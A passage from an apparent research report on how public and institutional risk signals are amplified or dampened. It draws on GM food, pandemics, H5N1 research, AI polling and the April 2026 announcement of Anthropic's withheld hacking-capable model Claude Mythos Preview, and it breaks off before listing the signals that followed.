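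The law still divided opinion. A coalition of 30 European farming and food organisations welcomed it, according to ISAAA's *Agri-Food Coalition in the EU Welcomes Approval of NGT Regulation* (2026), while a statement carried by EUbusiness' *New GMOs* (2026) accused the Parliament of failing to protect farmers, consumers and breeders. There is less evidence about what the public now thinks, and shoppers may not have changed their position even though European legislators have. *Building public trust and acceptance towards spray-on RNAi biopesticides*, a 2025 review, relies largely on older surveys of trust in GM food, including an American one from 2001.

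### Why AI may be harder to reject

More than a billion people use AI, and many can see that it saves them time or answers their questions. Few Europeans saw any similar benefit from GM soya in 1999. In this respect AI is more like the mobile phone, so a consumer boycott after an alarming disclosure seems unlikely. Opinions based on daily use should also change less after bad news than opinions about an ingredient that people had never knowingly tasted.

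But people who find a technology useful still care about its risks. In Gaskell and colleagues' survey, respondents who saw a benefit were 29 percentage points less likely to support GM food if they also saw a risk. Among those who saw no benefit, the difference was only 10 points, because few of them supported it anyway. If people think about AI the same way, news of a dangerous capability could change more minds among those who value AI than among those who never wanted it.

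The benefits people see also come from the products they already have. Someone who likes a chatbot that drafts letters gains nothing obvious from an unreleased model that can break into hospital computers, and could consistently use the first while demanding a ban on the second. Choice may matter too, since people decide whether to open a chatbot, much as they decided whether to buy the labelled tomato paste. People are more like the British shopper in 1996 who had just learned about the soya when an employer, a bank or a phone maker builds AI into a service they can't easily avoid.

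## Case evidence from pandemics and dangerous virus research

On 11 June 2009 the World Health Organization (WHO) declared the first influenza pandemic in 41 years. The virus, a new strain of H1N1 known as swine flu, had reached 74 countries. Some governments ordered tens of millions of doses of vaccine, but most people never took it, and the illness was mild in nearly everyone who caught it. Eleven years later, many of the same governments had weeks of warning about a much deadlier virus and did little. Between the two pandemics, scientists argued over whether to publish research on a dangerous laboratory-made virus that had harmed nobody.

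### The pandemic that looked like a false alarm

The early evidence in 2009 was frightening. WHO's *Strengthening Response to Pandemics and Other Public-Health Emergencies* (2011), the official review by outside experts, cites a study of 899 patients admitted to Mexican hospitals that spring. Of the 58 who became critically ill, 41% died, and the virus struck young people unusually hard. Planners were also ready for a lethal pandemic because they had spent a decade preparing for H5N1, a bird flu that killed about 60% of people with confirmed infections but rarely spread from person to person.

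Several European countries had "sleeping contracts" with vaccine makers that would take effect when WHO declared a pandemic. France ordered 94 million doses. By the following spring it had vaccinated 5.7 million people, cancelled 50 million doses and still had 25 million that would expire within the year. Poland refused to buy. Its health minister, Ewa Kopacz, objected to the price and to the manufacturers' demand that the government accept full responsibility for side effects.

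These figures come from *The handling of the H1N1 pandemic* (Flynn, 2010), a British politician's report for the Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe. Flynn accused WHO of vastly overrating the danger and suspected that drug companies had influenced the organization. In May 2009, weeks before declaring the pandemic, WHO removed a reference to "enormous numbers of deaths and illness" from an online description of pandemics. It also refused to name the members of its emergency committee. The assembly passed a critical resolution by 60 votes to one, with one abstention, according to *WHO flu misconduct debate polarising as independent review advances* (IP-Watch, 2010).

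The official review found no evidence of malfeasance. WHO's formal definition of a pandemic had depended only on how far a disease spread, and WHO had waited to declare one until the spread was undeniable. No critic had produced direct evidence of commercial influence. The review argued that critics should judge officials by what they knew at the time, and the severity was still very uncertain when countries had to order vaccine. But the review accepted much of the criticism of WHO's conduct. WHO had changed its web page without explanation, and its secrecy about the committee made people suspect it was hiding something. It had also stopped holding routine press conferences after declaring the pandemic, which left others to explain why the forecasts were changing.

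The review's defence is persuasive for orders governments placed in mid-2009 but weaker for later months. Flynn quotes Klaus Stöhr, who led WHO's pandemic planning until 2007, as saying that WHO failed that summer to read the signs from the southern hemisphere, where it was already winter. Flynn also complained that the chair of the emergency committee sat on the panel reviewing the committee's work. The chair later resigned from the panel.

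Describing the 2009 flu pandemic as "mild" needs qualification. By February 2010 WHO had counted about 16,000 deaths, but it included only laboratory-confirmed ones. *Preliminary Estimates of Mortality and Years of Life Lost* points out that the death tolls of earlier pandemics are much more complete because they are statistical estimates of all the extra deaths. *After 2015* gives an estimate of 280,000 deaths for 2009, which is within the normal yearly range for influenza. However, 87% of the Americans who died were under 65. Compared with a typical flu season, the risk of death was seven times higher for children and 12 times higher for working-age adults.

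Some of the apparent exaggeration came from how officials presented their forecasts. Britain's health department published a figure of 65,000 deaths, then cut it to 1,000 in early 2010. The first figure was the worst case in a planning range. Yet Flynn describes it as the number of deaths the department expected, and many newspaper readers probably understood it that way. Leung and Nicoll (2010), in *Reflections on Pandemic (H1N1) 2009 and the International Response*, warn against confusing possible outcomes that need preparation with the most likely outcome.

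### Does a false alarm weaken the next warning?

Warning fatigue occurs when people respond less to new warnings because earlier ones seemed false or excessive. Some evidence from after the 2009 flu pandemic fits this idea. In French national health surveys, the share of adults who were unfavourable to vaccination in general rose from about 10% in 2005 to 38% in 2010. *Low adherence to influenza vaccination campaigns* examines whether the handling of the pandemic explains low uptake in Italy's next flu campaign, particularly among people at high risk. That is possible, but low uptake in one country after one event can't show the cause.

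Institutions may also become reluctant to issue warnings. *COVID-19*, a review of WHO's leadership in successive pandemics, suggests that the accusations of 2009 made WHO more cautious about declaring emergencies. The slow response to Ebola in West Africa in 2014 fits this account. According to *A Critical Appraisal of the World Health Organization's International Health Regulations (2005)*, later inquiries held that better preparation and a faster response might have prevented most of the 11,000 deaths. But WHO was also short of money, and many countries lacked the staff and laboratories to detect an outbreak, so fear of another scandal explains at most part of the delay.

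Weather forecasters issue warnings often enough to allow better tests of how people respond after false alarms, and the results conflict. Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter found in 2009 that American tornadoes killed and injured more people in areas with more false alarms. A false alarm rate one standard deviation higher was associated with 12% to 29% more deaths. Kirstin Dow and Susan Cutter studied coastal residents of the Carolinas after two hurricanes threatened them in the summer of 1996. The first was a false alarm for many residents, but this had little influence on whether they left for the second. Perhaps people forgive a hurricane forecast more easily because they can watch the storm turn away. They have no such explanation when a pandemic turns out milder than feared.

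Too much else happened between 2009 and 2020 to isolate the effect of swine flu. Taiwan and Hong Kong, which had suffered badly from the respiratory disease SARS in 2003, reacted quickly in January 2020. So did South Korea, which had had an outbreak of a related disease, MERS, in 2015. Europeans' most recent memory of a pandemic was of wasted swine flu vaccine. This contrast is consistent with warning fatigue, but Europe had also never had an outbreak like those that led these places to build up testing and contact tracing.

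### January to March 2020

Doctors in Wuhan noticed unusual clusters of pneumonia in late December 2019, and WHO declared an international emergency on 30 January 2020. *COVID-19: Make It the Last Pandemic* (2021), an independent panel's report on the response, found that the procedures leading to this declaration were much too slow and that too many countries then took a "wait and see" approach for a month. Health Policy Watch's *Sweeping Report on COVID Pandemic* quotes the panel's description of February 2020 as a "lost month". Heather Hallett, chair of the UK Covid-19 Inquiry, used the same phrase in her statement on its *Module 2 Report*. She said the warning signs were there once scientific advisers knew that the virus had spread beyond China and was causing far more serious illness in China than official figures showed.

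Officials' reassurances helped dampen early warnings about Covid-19. According to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Inquiry publishes second report and 19 recommendations* (2025), misleading assurances from the health department and a widespread belief that Britain was well prepared compounded the governments' failure to see the scale of the threat. The Doctor, the British Medical Association's magazine, reports that the prime minister did not chair a meeting of the emergency committee, COBRA, until 2 March. By then the virus was spreading in Italy. In the United States, President Trump said on 26 February that the country's 15 cases would soon be close to zero.

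Ordinary people weakened the signal too. *The social amplification and attenuation of COVID-19 risk perception*, the study of tweets about masks, includes a 3 March tweet from a Texan who wrote that the virus was on the same level as flu and urged people to go on their trips. On 16 March someone in Indiana wrote that the state had had 54 flu deaths and no COVID-19 deaths, and that nobody had closed the bars over flu. The numbers may have been right at the time, but the tweet compared a disease late in its season with one that had just arrived. Such comparisons may backfire when officials offer them to worried people, but here they came from people who weren't yet worried, and gave them a reason to carry on as normal.

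In Britain, a prediction about fatigue also seems to have contributed to the delay. Officials argued in March that if restrictions began too early, people would tire of them before the peak. Wood (2020) reported in *Government delayed lockdown over fears of ‘behavioural fatigue’* that Robert West, who served on the government's behavioural advisory group, later said "behavioural fatigue" did not exist in behavioural science. Hallett (2025) found in *Modules 2, 2A, 2B, 2C* that because behavioural advice came from several groups, sometimes nobody was accountable for it, and gave behavioural fatigue as an example.

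The delay ended when the consequences became visible nearby. Hospitals in northern Italy ran out of intensive-care beds, and other Europeans saw the pictures. On 11 March WHO called the outbreak a pandemic, and that evening America's National Basketball Association suspended its season after a player tested positive. On 16 March a team at Imperial College London published a model in which an unchecked epidemic would kill about 510,000 people in Great Britain and 2.2 million in the United States. That day the British government advised people to avoid social contact, and a week later it imposed a lockdown. Several of these signals arrived within days, so nobody can say which mattered most.

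According to modelling cited by the British inquiry, a lockdown one week earlier would have meant about 23,000 fewer deaths in England by 1 July. The figure depends on assumptions about how people would have behaved, but a large effect is plausible. If infections double every three days, a week's delay multiplies them by about five.

### The same mask, two opposite signals

Amplification and attenuation can happen at the same time. The mask study covered 7,024 American tweets by 6,286 users from 24 January to 7 July 2020. Three researchers developed themes from the tweets and sorted the tweets by hand. The largest theme, at 32% of tweets, was other people's behaviour. In early February, a tweet from Pennsylvania described masked passengers on Philadelphia trains as frightening. In late May, a Californian was alarmed by shoppers without masks and predicted a second wave by July. Masks had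 changed from a sign of danger to a sign of protection, partly because the CDC, the American public-health agency, reversed its advice on 3 April and recommended them for everyone.

Tweets about how severe the disease was made up 18% of the total and increased over the five months. Some users passed on death counts or described the death of a friend's parent, while one reported going out among crowds every weekend without a mask and never having symptoms. Political tweets also made up 18% and increased steadily, and by the summer some users treated masks as a sign of party loyalty. The study measured only how common each theme was, so it can't show whether alarming tweets outnumbered reassuring ones. It also covered only users who shared their location and did not record how anyone voted.

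Surveys show the political division more directly. Pew Research Center found in March 2020 that 59% of Democrats and 33% of Republicans considered the virus a major threat to Americans' health. By July the figures were 85% and 46%, so the gap had widened from 26 to 39 percentage points. Behaviour also differed. Anton Gollwitzer and colleagues used location data from about 15 million smartphones a day and found 14% less physical distancing between March and May in counties that had voted for Trump in 2016 than in those that had voted for Hillary Clinton. Differences in jobs and population density may explain some of this gap, although the researchers tried to adjust for them.

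People can also accept that a danger is growing while discounting their own risk. Toby Wise and colleagues surveyed 1,591 Americans, some of them repeatedly, during the first week after WHO called COVID-19 a pandemic. Respondents became more aware of the risk and took more precautions as the week went on, yet on average they thought they were less likely to catch the virus than the average American. One subgroup saw little risk and barely changed its behavior.

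Two Chinese surveys from February 2020, covering 1,946 people, suggest that the effect of a warning also depends on who passes it on (Zhao and Wu, 2021, *From Information Exposure to Protective Behaviors*). People who heard more about the virus from family, friends and acquaintances felt more threatened and less able to protect themselves. Those who followed more news also felt more threatened, but more able to protect themselves. Taking precautions such as handwashing was strongly linked to people's belief that the precautions worked and that they could carry them out (a path coefficient of 0.76). It had a slightly negative link with perceived threat (−0.06), so a warning may need to include actions people can take.

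Xu (2021) analysed 1,537 survey responses in *Media, Trust in Government, and Risk Perception of COVID-19*. People who were more concerned about the outbreak generally perceived more risk, but this link was weaker among those who trusted the government to handle it. Use of unofficial channels, such as friends and personal social-media accounts, strengthened the link between concern and worry about infection. Both surveys questioned unrepresentative online samples at a single point in time, so the direction of cause is uncertain; frightened people may turn to their friends more, for example. Trust also isn't always helpful. In Britain, trust in official preparations delayed action.

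The political split has led some researchers to argue that the framework starts too late. The Communication Initiative's *Vaccines and the Social Amplification of Risk* summarises a 2022 paper in which Larson, Lin and Goble propose adding the context before an event, including polarisation and trust in authorities. They also want it to cover the speed and software of social media. These additions would help the framework describe 2020 more realistically, but they would also lengthen its list of influences, which are already unweighted.

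### A dangerous virus that had hurt nobody

The closest biological parallel to an AI disclosure began in September 2011, when the Dutch virologist Ron Fouchier announced at a conference in Malta that his team had made a form of H5N1 that could spread through the air between mammals. A group led by Yoshihiro Kawaoka at the University of Wisconsin–Madison had separately reached a similar result. The experiments had made nobody ill, but their signal value was high. H5N1 had caused few human deaths mainly because it spread poorly between people, and the experiments suggested this might not last. They also raised the possibility that the virus could escape from a laboratory or that someone could copy the work to do harm.

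Experts were the first to amplify the news. Fouchier told *Science* magazine that this was probably one of the most dangerous viruses anyone could make. Paul Keim, chair of the US government's National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, told the same magazine that anthrax was not scary in comparison. In December the board advised *Science* and *Nature*, the journals considering the two papers, to publish the general conclusions without the details that would let others repeat the work. It had never recommended withholding results before. In January 2012 *The New York Times* ran an editorial headed "An Engineered Doomsday".

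Other scientists objected that health officials in countries with H5N1 needed the details to recognise dangerous changes in wild viruses. Some also doubted the 60% death rate, because people with mild infections would rarely go to hospital and so would not be counted. On 20 January, 39 leading flu researchers, including Fouchier and Kawaoka, announced a 60-day pause in this type of research, but the pause lasted a year.

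The advice to withhold the details lasted about three months. In February a WHO meeting of experts, most of them flu specialists, favoured full publication after a delay. Fouchier then explained that his virus was less lethal to the laboratory animals than many press reports had implied. In late March the biosecurity board reviewed revised versions of both papers and supported full publication, unanimously for Kawaoka's and by 12 votes to six for Fouchier's. The board had new information about the risks and benefits, and officials had found no workable way to give the details only to people who needed them. Michael Osterholm, a board member, complained that the experts who briefed it had been one-sided. Both papers appeared in full by the end of June.

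The policy effects outlasted the argument over publication. On 29 March 2012 the US government ordered agencies to review research on dangerous pathogens that others could misuse. In 2014, after accidents at federal laboratories, it paused funding for experiments that might make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous. It lifted the pause in 2017 and introduced a new review system. In May 2025 President Trump ordered another pause until a stricter policy was ready. By then the dispute over whether COVID-19 had come from a laboratory had made the subject partisan, so the 2011 announcement can't account for all of these rules. But it established the question of whether anyone should do such experiments at all, which officials kept returning to.

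Most of this response came from scientists, journal editors and officials. There were no mass evacuations or boycotts, and most people had nothing they could usefully do. The case suggests that a disclosure can change policy without first alarming much of the public if a few well-placed specialists take it seriously.

### Growing epidemics and hidden capabilities

An epidemic eventually forces people to pay attention. If deaths double every three days, ten become a thousand in less than three weeks, and someone who ignored the first reports will soon know a patient or find the local school closed. But a dangerous AI capability, such as breaking into hospital networks, might exist for months without any change that most people could notice, and people might not be able to tell that AI was involved in a well-hidden attack. The person in Indiana who counted no local deaths in March 2020 soon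 had some to count, but a similar count for AI could stay at zero until the first serious attack.

The H5N1 dispute is a better guide to that situation because outsiders depended on specialists to tell them the danger existed. It also shows a limit of secrecy, since two teams had reached similar results separately and suppressing one paper might have gained little time. A company that withholds an AI model faces the same problem if its rivals are close behind.

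False alarms about AI will also be harder to identify. By 2010 researchers could estimate how many people swine flu had killed and compare the total with the forecasts. No known outbreak has come from the H5N1 experiments, but that could mean the danger was small, the precautions worked or the world has been lucky. If nothing happened after an AI warning, the same uncertainty would remain, and people could tire of such warnings even though no one had shown they were wrong.

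## Evidence from news analysis and opinion polls about AI

The H5N1 dispute began with specialists' statements about a virus that had harmed nobody, and public worry about AI seems to have begun in a similar way. *The role of experts in the public perception of risk* (Neri and Cozman, 2020) applied the framework to Twitter data from 2007 to 2018 to find when people began associating AI with risk. The association became popular after the fourth quarter of 2014 and mostly concerned existential risk, the possibility of AI wiping out humanity. It came from experts' public statements of fear rather than from disasters. In December 2014, for example, the physicist Stephen Hawking told the BBC that AI could end the human race.

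Neri and Cozman's finding gives experts a larger role than other amplification stations, because newspapers and friends would have had little to pass on without the experts' statements. Fame may matter as much as expertise, since Hawking was not an AI researcher. But tweets linking AI to danger don't measure how many people were worried, and Twitter users were not typical of the public.

### Korean news and its readers

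Kim and Jung (2025), in *How Generative AI Went From Innovation to Risk*, compared South Korean news coverage of generative AI with readers' comments on it. They collected 56,468 articles that 115 outlets published on Naver, the country's largest news portal, between January 2023 and June 2024. They also collected up to ten comments per article, those with the most likes minus dislikes, for a total of 68,393.

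Software then grouped the texts by meaning. The largest topics in the news were about business, including company adoption of AI, robots, the chip makers Samsung and SK Hynix, and share prices. The largest topic in the comments was short selling, or betting that a share price will fall, followed by smartphones. Other big topics included the regulation of games and losses on cryptocurrencies. The grouping was rough, and the software put one reader's fear that ChatGPT would lead to a world like the film *Terminator* in the cryptocurrency topic.

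To compare the two sets of texts with known dangers, Kim and Jung took definitions of 22 risks of generative AI from earlier research. Software turned each definition, and the text in each topic, into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. They measured the similarity of two vectors A and B by the cosine of the angle between them:

similarity = (A · B) / (|A| × |B|)

The top of the fraction multiplies the matching numbers in the two vectors and adds the results, and the bottom multiplies the vectors' lengths. Suppose each vector had only two numbers, the first for hacking and the second for money. A risk definition at (4, 3) and an article at (3, 4) would score 24/25, or 0.96. An article purely about money, at (0, 5), would score 15/25, or 0.6. Real vectors have hundreds of numbers, and those numbers don't have such neat meanings.

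| Rank | News articles | Comments |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Cybersecurity (0.576) | Misuse (0.507) |
| 2 | Misuse (0.558) | Industry disruption (0.506) |
| 3 | Industry disruption (0.518) | Governance (0.492) |
| 4 | Governance (0.510) | Labour market (0.483) |
| 5 | Hallucination (0.508) | Leakage of data (0.482) |

Kim and Jung conclude that the media and the public stressed different risks. The scores support this only weakly, because three of the five risks are in both lists. Kim and Jung also treat scores below 0.5 as not meaningful, and only two risks in the comments exceed that threshold, each by less than 0.01. The definitions of the risks also overlap. For instance, the definition of misuse includes a sentence about the digital divide that is also the definition of another risk.

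A bigger weakness is that the measure can detect whether a text discusses a risk but not whether it expresses alarm. "AI will stop hackers" and "AI will help hackers" share most of their words and would probably score about the same when compared with a definition of cybersecurity risk. Kim and Jung acknowledge that they had no fully objective measure of how much either group amplified or attenuated a risk.

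Kim and Jung also found that the media had limited influence on the comments, since the topics outlets promoted often did not appear there. This is fairly convincing evidence, because comments under an article would normally stick to its subject. But they did not track readers before and after they read the news, so readers may have absorbed a warning and then chosen to write about their shares.

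### AI harms in the news of 27 countries

*Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) examined which harms English-language national outlets in 27 countries attributed to AI between January 2022 and October 2024. The study used OpenAI's GPT-4o to find 16,312 articles that described at least one negative effect of AI and to sort the effects into categories. Of these articles, 50.6% covered societal risks, such as lost jobs and political deception, and 32.9% covered legal and rights-related risks, such as privacy and discrimination. Only 7.2% covered existential risks, and 1.9% covered environmental ones.

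Existential risk was therefore a small part of this coverage, although it had dominated earlier tweets linking AI with risk. This doesn't prove that attention to existential risk declined, because newspapers and tweets differ. A small share of coverage may also attract a large share of the audience. Kim and Jung cite Schwarz's study of 501 of the most-viewed YouTube videos about AI, which found that users were more likely to watch and comment on those that emphasised the threat to society.

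The percentages are approximate. Allaham and colleagues could retrieve only about a quarter of the articles they had selected, mostly because of paywalls and missing pages. GPT-4o's categories often differed from those of human readers, so the researchers analysed only the six of 12 categories that it recognised most reliably. They left out the category of system and operational risks, which is probably the closest to AI that attacks computer networks.

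### Attention, concern, priority and behaviour

These studies of text all end before the AI disclosures of 2026, so the evidence about public reactions to those events comes mainly from polls. Polls can measure attention (how much people hear about AI), concern (how worried they are or how much harm they expect), priority (how they rank AI against other issues when they have to choose) and behaviour (what they do, such as using chatbots less). Any of these can change while the others stay the same.

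Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) is the most useful poll for the spring because it interviewed mostly the same people before and after the disclosure of Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. About 1,300 American adults answered each round, the first in February and March and the second in June and July, and 1,241 took part in both. The share who had heard at least a moderate amount about AI hardly changed, from 78% in the first round to 76% in the second. However, the question was about AI in general, so people could have heard a great deal about Mythos in April and less about other AI news.

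Concern did not rise either. The share of respondents who expected AI to have a negative effect on the United States over the next ten years went from 42% to 39%, a change well within sampling error.

Other polls show that concern had risen earlier. Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) found that 44% of Americans in April 2025 thought AI would do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives. The figure was 55% in March 2026, according to Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), and 53% in a third Quinnipiac poll, released on 30 September. Interviewing for the March poll ended on the 23rd, before the press reported the leak about Mythos, so the 11-point rise came before the disclosure. Concern then stayed about level through a summer of AI news and the first insider warnings of autumn 2026.

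Pew Research Center has asked a similar question every year since 2021. *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (McClain and Park, 2026) reports that 52% of Americans were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life in June 2026, about 11 weeks after the disclosure. The figure was 37% in 2021 and 38% in 2022. It rose to 52% in 2023, after the release of ChatGPT, and has stayed between 50% and 52% since. The 2023 jump can't be credited to one product launch, but there was no comparable jump in 2026.

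AI was a low priority for most voters, including many who feared it would cause human extinction. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) reports a poll of 3,008 registered voters by the magazine *The Argument* in late May and early June. In the poll, 27% thought humanity was likely to go extinct because of AI, but only 6% named AI as one of their top two issues. A quarter of all voters thought extinction likely and left AI out of their top two. The title's "don't care" is too harsh, because people can take a distant danger seriously and still give priority to immediate concerns such as rent.

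Polls that don't make people choose between priorities give a very different impression. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that eight in ten Americans told AP-NORC, a polling centre, that the government should prioritise keeping AI under human control. About as many said it should prioritise protecting workers, since they rated each aim separately and could call several important. These ratings measure support for a goal, but not whether anyone would change their vote for it.

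The table brings together the repeated questions. Priority is missing because one reading can't show a change.

| What the question measures | Answer | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Attention | Heard at least a moderate amount about AI (Annenberg Public Policy Center) | 78% (Feb–Mar 2026) | 76% (Jun–Jul 2026) |
| Concern | AI's effect on the US will be negative (Annenberg Public Policy Center) | 42% (Feb–Mar 2026) | 39% (Jun–Jul 2026) |
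| Concern | More harm than good in daily life (Quinnipiac University) | 55% (Mar 2026) | 53% (Sep 2026) |
| Concern | More concerned than excited (McClain and Park) | 50% (Jun 2025) | 52% (Jun 2026) |
| Behaviour | Did not use AI in the past month (Annenberg Public Policy Center) | 16% (Feb–Mar 2026) | 21% (Jun–Jul 2026) |
| Local opposition | Against new data centres in their area (Annenberg Public Policy Center) | 49% (Feb–Mar 2026) | 61% (Jun–Jul 2026) |

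Opposition to data centres rose the most, by about 12 points (95% confidence interval roughly 7 to 17). It rose by a similar amount among people who answered both times, so a change in who took part can't explain the increase. Telling a pollster that you oppose a data centre is closer to action than expressing general worry, though it is not quite behaviour. A local site also gives people something to fight, as reactors did in the 1970s.

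Many people who opposed a data centre in their community had ordinary local objections, so it would be a mistake to read this rise as fear of powerful AI. In Quinnipiac's March poll, 72% of these opponents cited electricity costs, 64% water use and 41% noise. Quinnipiac offered only those three reasons, so respondents could not choose the danger of the technology itself.

### Do people who fear AI keep using it?

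People are often described as alarmed about AI but still using it, and some evidence fits that description. RealClearPolling's *To AI or Not To AI?* cites an Ipsos poll in which 63% of American adults said that AI products made them nervous and 63% expected to use AI tools more in the future. At least 26% must have said both, because the two groups add up to 126%.

In Annenberg data from June and July, 54% of people who had not used AI in the past month expected it to have a negative effect on the country, compared with 40% of light users and 29% of heavy users. After weighting by group size, these figures imply that about 71% of the people who expected a negative effect had used AI in the past month, compared with about 90% of those who expected a positive effect. So most pessimists use AI, but they are less likely to use it than optimists. It is unclear whether people avoid AI because they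 distrust it or distrust it because they have little experience of it.

Use of AI and concern about it also change separately over time. Between April 2025 and March 2026, the share of Americans who told Quinnipiac they had used AI to research a topic rose from 37% to 51%, while the share who expected AI to do more harm than good also rose. Then, in the Annenberg survey, daily or almost daily use fell from 22% to 16% between the spring and the summer, although concern had not increased. School holidays may explain part of the fall, but use also fell among people over 65. This is only one survey, so it is weak evidence that people are actually using AI less.

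Chatbot use is a poor measure of how seriously people take a disclosure, because giving up a chatbot would not protect anyone from a model that a company, a government or a criminal runs elsewhere. Calls to legislators, donations or votes would be better measures, but none of these polls recorded them.

### Why a poll before and a poll after are not enough

A poll taken after an event can differ from an earlier one for many reasons. Between June 2025 and June 2026, the share of adults under 30 who told Pew they were more concerned than excited about AI rose from 47% to 55%. That increase may have continued a trend rather than resulted from the Mythos disclosure, because the share had also risen by eight points the year before, from 39% to 47%. Worry about work could explain both increases. The share of under-30s who expected AI to reduce the number of jobs rose from 61% in 2024 to 73% in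 2026.

An unchanged poll result is also hard to interpret. Between Quinnipiac's March and September polls, Americans heard about the Mythos disclosure, data centres, jobs and an election campaign, as well as the insider warnings. One event may have raised concern while another lowered it. Concern could also have risen in April and fallen by June, as worry about GM food seems to have done in Britain in 1999. And a poll of about 1,400 people can miss a small change. If Quinnipiac's September sample was similar to its March one, the margin of error on the difference was almost five points.

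An unchanged total may even include people who moved in opposite directions. Individuals' answers to Annenberg's question about AI's effect on the country had a correlation of 0.64 between the two rounds, so many people changed their answers, though some of that is the ordinary inconsistency of survey respondents. The share who were pessimistic rose from 46% in the spring to 54% in the summer among people who had not used AI recently, but fell from 34% to 29% among heavy users. This resembles the simulation based on the triclosan experiment, in which the same message alarmed worried groups and reassured calm ones. But the survey groups were fairly small, and some people switched groups as their use changed.

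To isolate the effect of a disclosure, researchers need to compare people who have heard about it with similar people who haven't. They could show the announcement to a random half of a sample or, if the news breaks during a survey, compare answers from the days just before and after. Both methods are incomplete, because the experiment leaves out weeks of conversation and coverage, and the survey comparison captures only the first reaction.

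Judging by the spring polls, a large increase in concern that lasted until summer is still unlikely. The confidence interval for the change in Annenberg's measure runs from a fall of about seven points to a rise of 2.4. If politicians reacted strongly to the April disclosure, they were probably not responding to a lasting surge of public fear. They may have been responding to earlier demands for regulation. In March, 74% of Americans told Quinnipiac that the government was not doing enough to regulate AI.

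### Distrust of the messenger

In Quinnipiac's September poll, 74% of Americans had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, including 45% who had none. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) reports that trust in businesses to use AI responsibly fell slightly, from 31% in 2025 to 27% in 2026. The polls measured different kinds of trust, so they don't show that trust in the companies' leaders has fallen, but they do show that it was low when the autumn warnings arrived.

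A laboratory that announces a dangerous capability is therefore talking to a largely sceptical audience. Distrust could lead people to dismiss the warning as advertising, or to believe in the danger but doubt that the company can control it. The second reaction seems common, since 86% of people in the same poll wanted AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if that slowed development. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that politicians were not much more trusted on the issue. Few Americans thought either major party had an advantage in handling AI, and 67% disapproved of President Trump's performance on it.

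### How the question changes the level of fear

About a quarter to almost three-quarters of Americans seem to fear that AI will destroy humanity, depending on the poll.

| What respondents said in 2026 | Share | Source |
|---|---:|---|
| Humanity is likely to go extinct because of AI | 27% | Jain, May–June |
| Very or somewhat concerned that AI will cause the end of the human race | 45% | YouGov, March–April |
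| Very or somewhat concerned that future AI could potentially threaten human survival | 73% | Quinnipiac University, September |

Asking whether something is "likely" calls for a judgement of probability, but people can be concerned about something they consider improbable. Quinnipiac's wording is even easier to agree with, because something that "could potentially threaten" survival need not end it. The form of the poll may also matter. YouGov (2026) asked its question online and 18% answered that they were not sure, while only about 2% of Quinnipiac's respondents gave no opinion. Much or all of the 28-point difference between the 45% from spring and the 73% from September could be due to the different questions rather than a surge in fear.

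The 45% that YouGov found in spring 2026 was a return to the level of three years earlier. When YouGov asked the same question in April 2023, 46% of American adults were very or somewhat concerned that AI would end the human race. The figure was 43% that November, according to YouGov (2023), and MarketingProfs reports that it had fallen to 36% by the end of 2024. YouGov finished the 2026 interviews after the Mythos leak but a few days before the official announcement, so the announcement can't explain the rise.

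Offering a middle option also changes poll results. Gallup lets people answer that AI does equal amounts of harm and good, and 52% chose that in 2026. Another 39% said it does more harm than good, well below Quinnipiac's 53% and 55%, although the questions also differed, with one pollster asking about society and the other about daily life. Gallup's 39% was up from 31% in 2025, and Quinnipiac's figure also rose over roughly the same period. Changes in answers to the same question are usually more informative than the level in any one poll.

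Answers about extinction may be especially unstable, because few people have a settled view on it. In one YouGov survey, 41% were concerned that "a technology" would end the human race, while 45% said so of AI in spring 2026. Since AI is a technology, the first figure should be at least as high as the second. The gap is small enough to be chance, but naming a particular danger may also make it easier to imagine. Android Central reported on an October 2025 poll in which most Americans thought AI would destroy humanity one day, but 61% also thought it somewhat or very likely that AI would never surpass human intelligence.

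## The disclosure of Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, an AI model that it considered too skilled at hacking to release to the public. Within ten days, finance ministers and central bankers from several countries were discussing it in Washington. Many of the people who relayed the news did so publicly and on a known date, so the signal can be traced from one amplification station to the next.

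### What Anthropic announced and what it held back

Anthropic reported that in a few weeks it had used the model to find thousands of serious software flaws unknown to the developers, including some in every major operating system and web browser. The model could often also work out, with almost no human help, how an attacker would exploit a flaw. One flaw had gone unnoticed for 27 years in an operating system known for its security. Another was in video software, in a line of code that automated tools had tested five million times.

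Anthropic had not trained the model specifically to hack. According to *Treasury Secretary and Federal Reserve Chair Warn Bank CEOs About Cybersecurity Risks* (2026), a memo by the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell, the company described its hacking ability as a by-product of general improvements in coding, reasoning and autonomy. If so, other laboratories' models were likely to acquire the same ability, whether or not their makers wanted it.

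Anthropic withheld the model from general release, along with the details of flaws that nobody had repaired yet, which were more than 99% of the total by its own count. For many of these flaws, it published a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from a text. The hash doesn't reveal the text, but it lets anyone check later that the text hasn't changed. Outsiders couldn't judge what Anthropic knew in April, but they would eventually be able to confirm it.

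Anthropic said defenders needed a head start because similar models would soon spread, possibly to people who would misuse them. Through Project Glasswing, it let eleven partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the bank JPMorganChase, use the model to find and repair flaws in their own systems. It also let in more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in free use, gave $4 million to open-source security groups and promised a public report within 90 days. It said it hoped to offer models of this class to all its users once it had safeguards that could block the most dangerous requests.

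### Who passed the warning on, and when

Accounts differ on when US officials met the heads of the big banks, but the best evidence points to Tuesday 7 April, the day of the announcement. Bloomberg broke the story, and its *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic’s New AI* (2026) gives that date and places the meeting at the Treasury's headquarters, citing people familiar with it. The Sullivan & Cromwell memo gives the same date, though it relied on press reports. Officials are therefore very unlikely to have been reacting to news coverage of the announcement, and Anthropic had briefed them beforehand.

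The main signals over the next three weeks were these:

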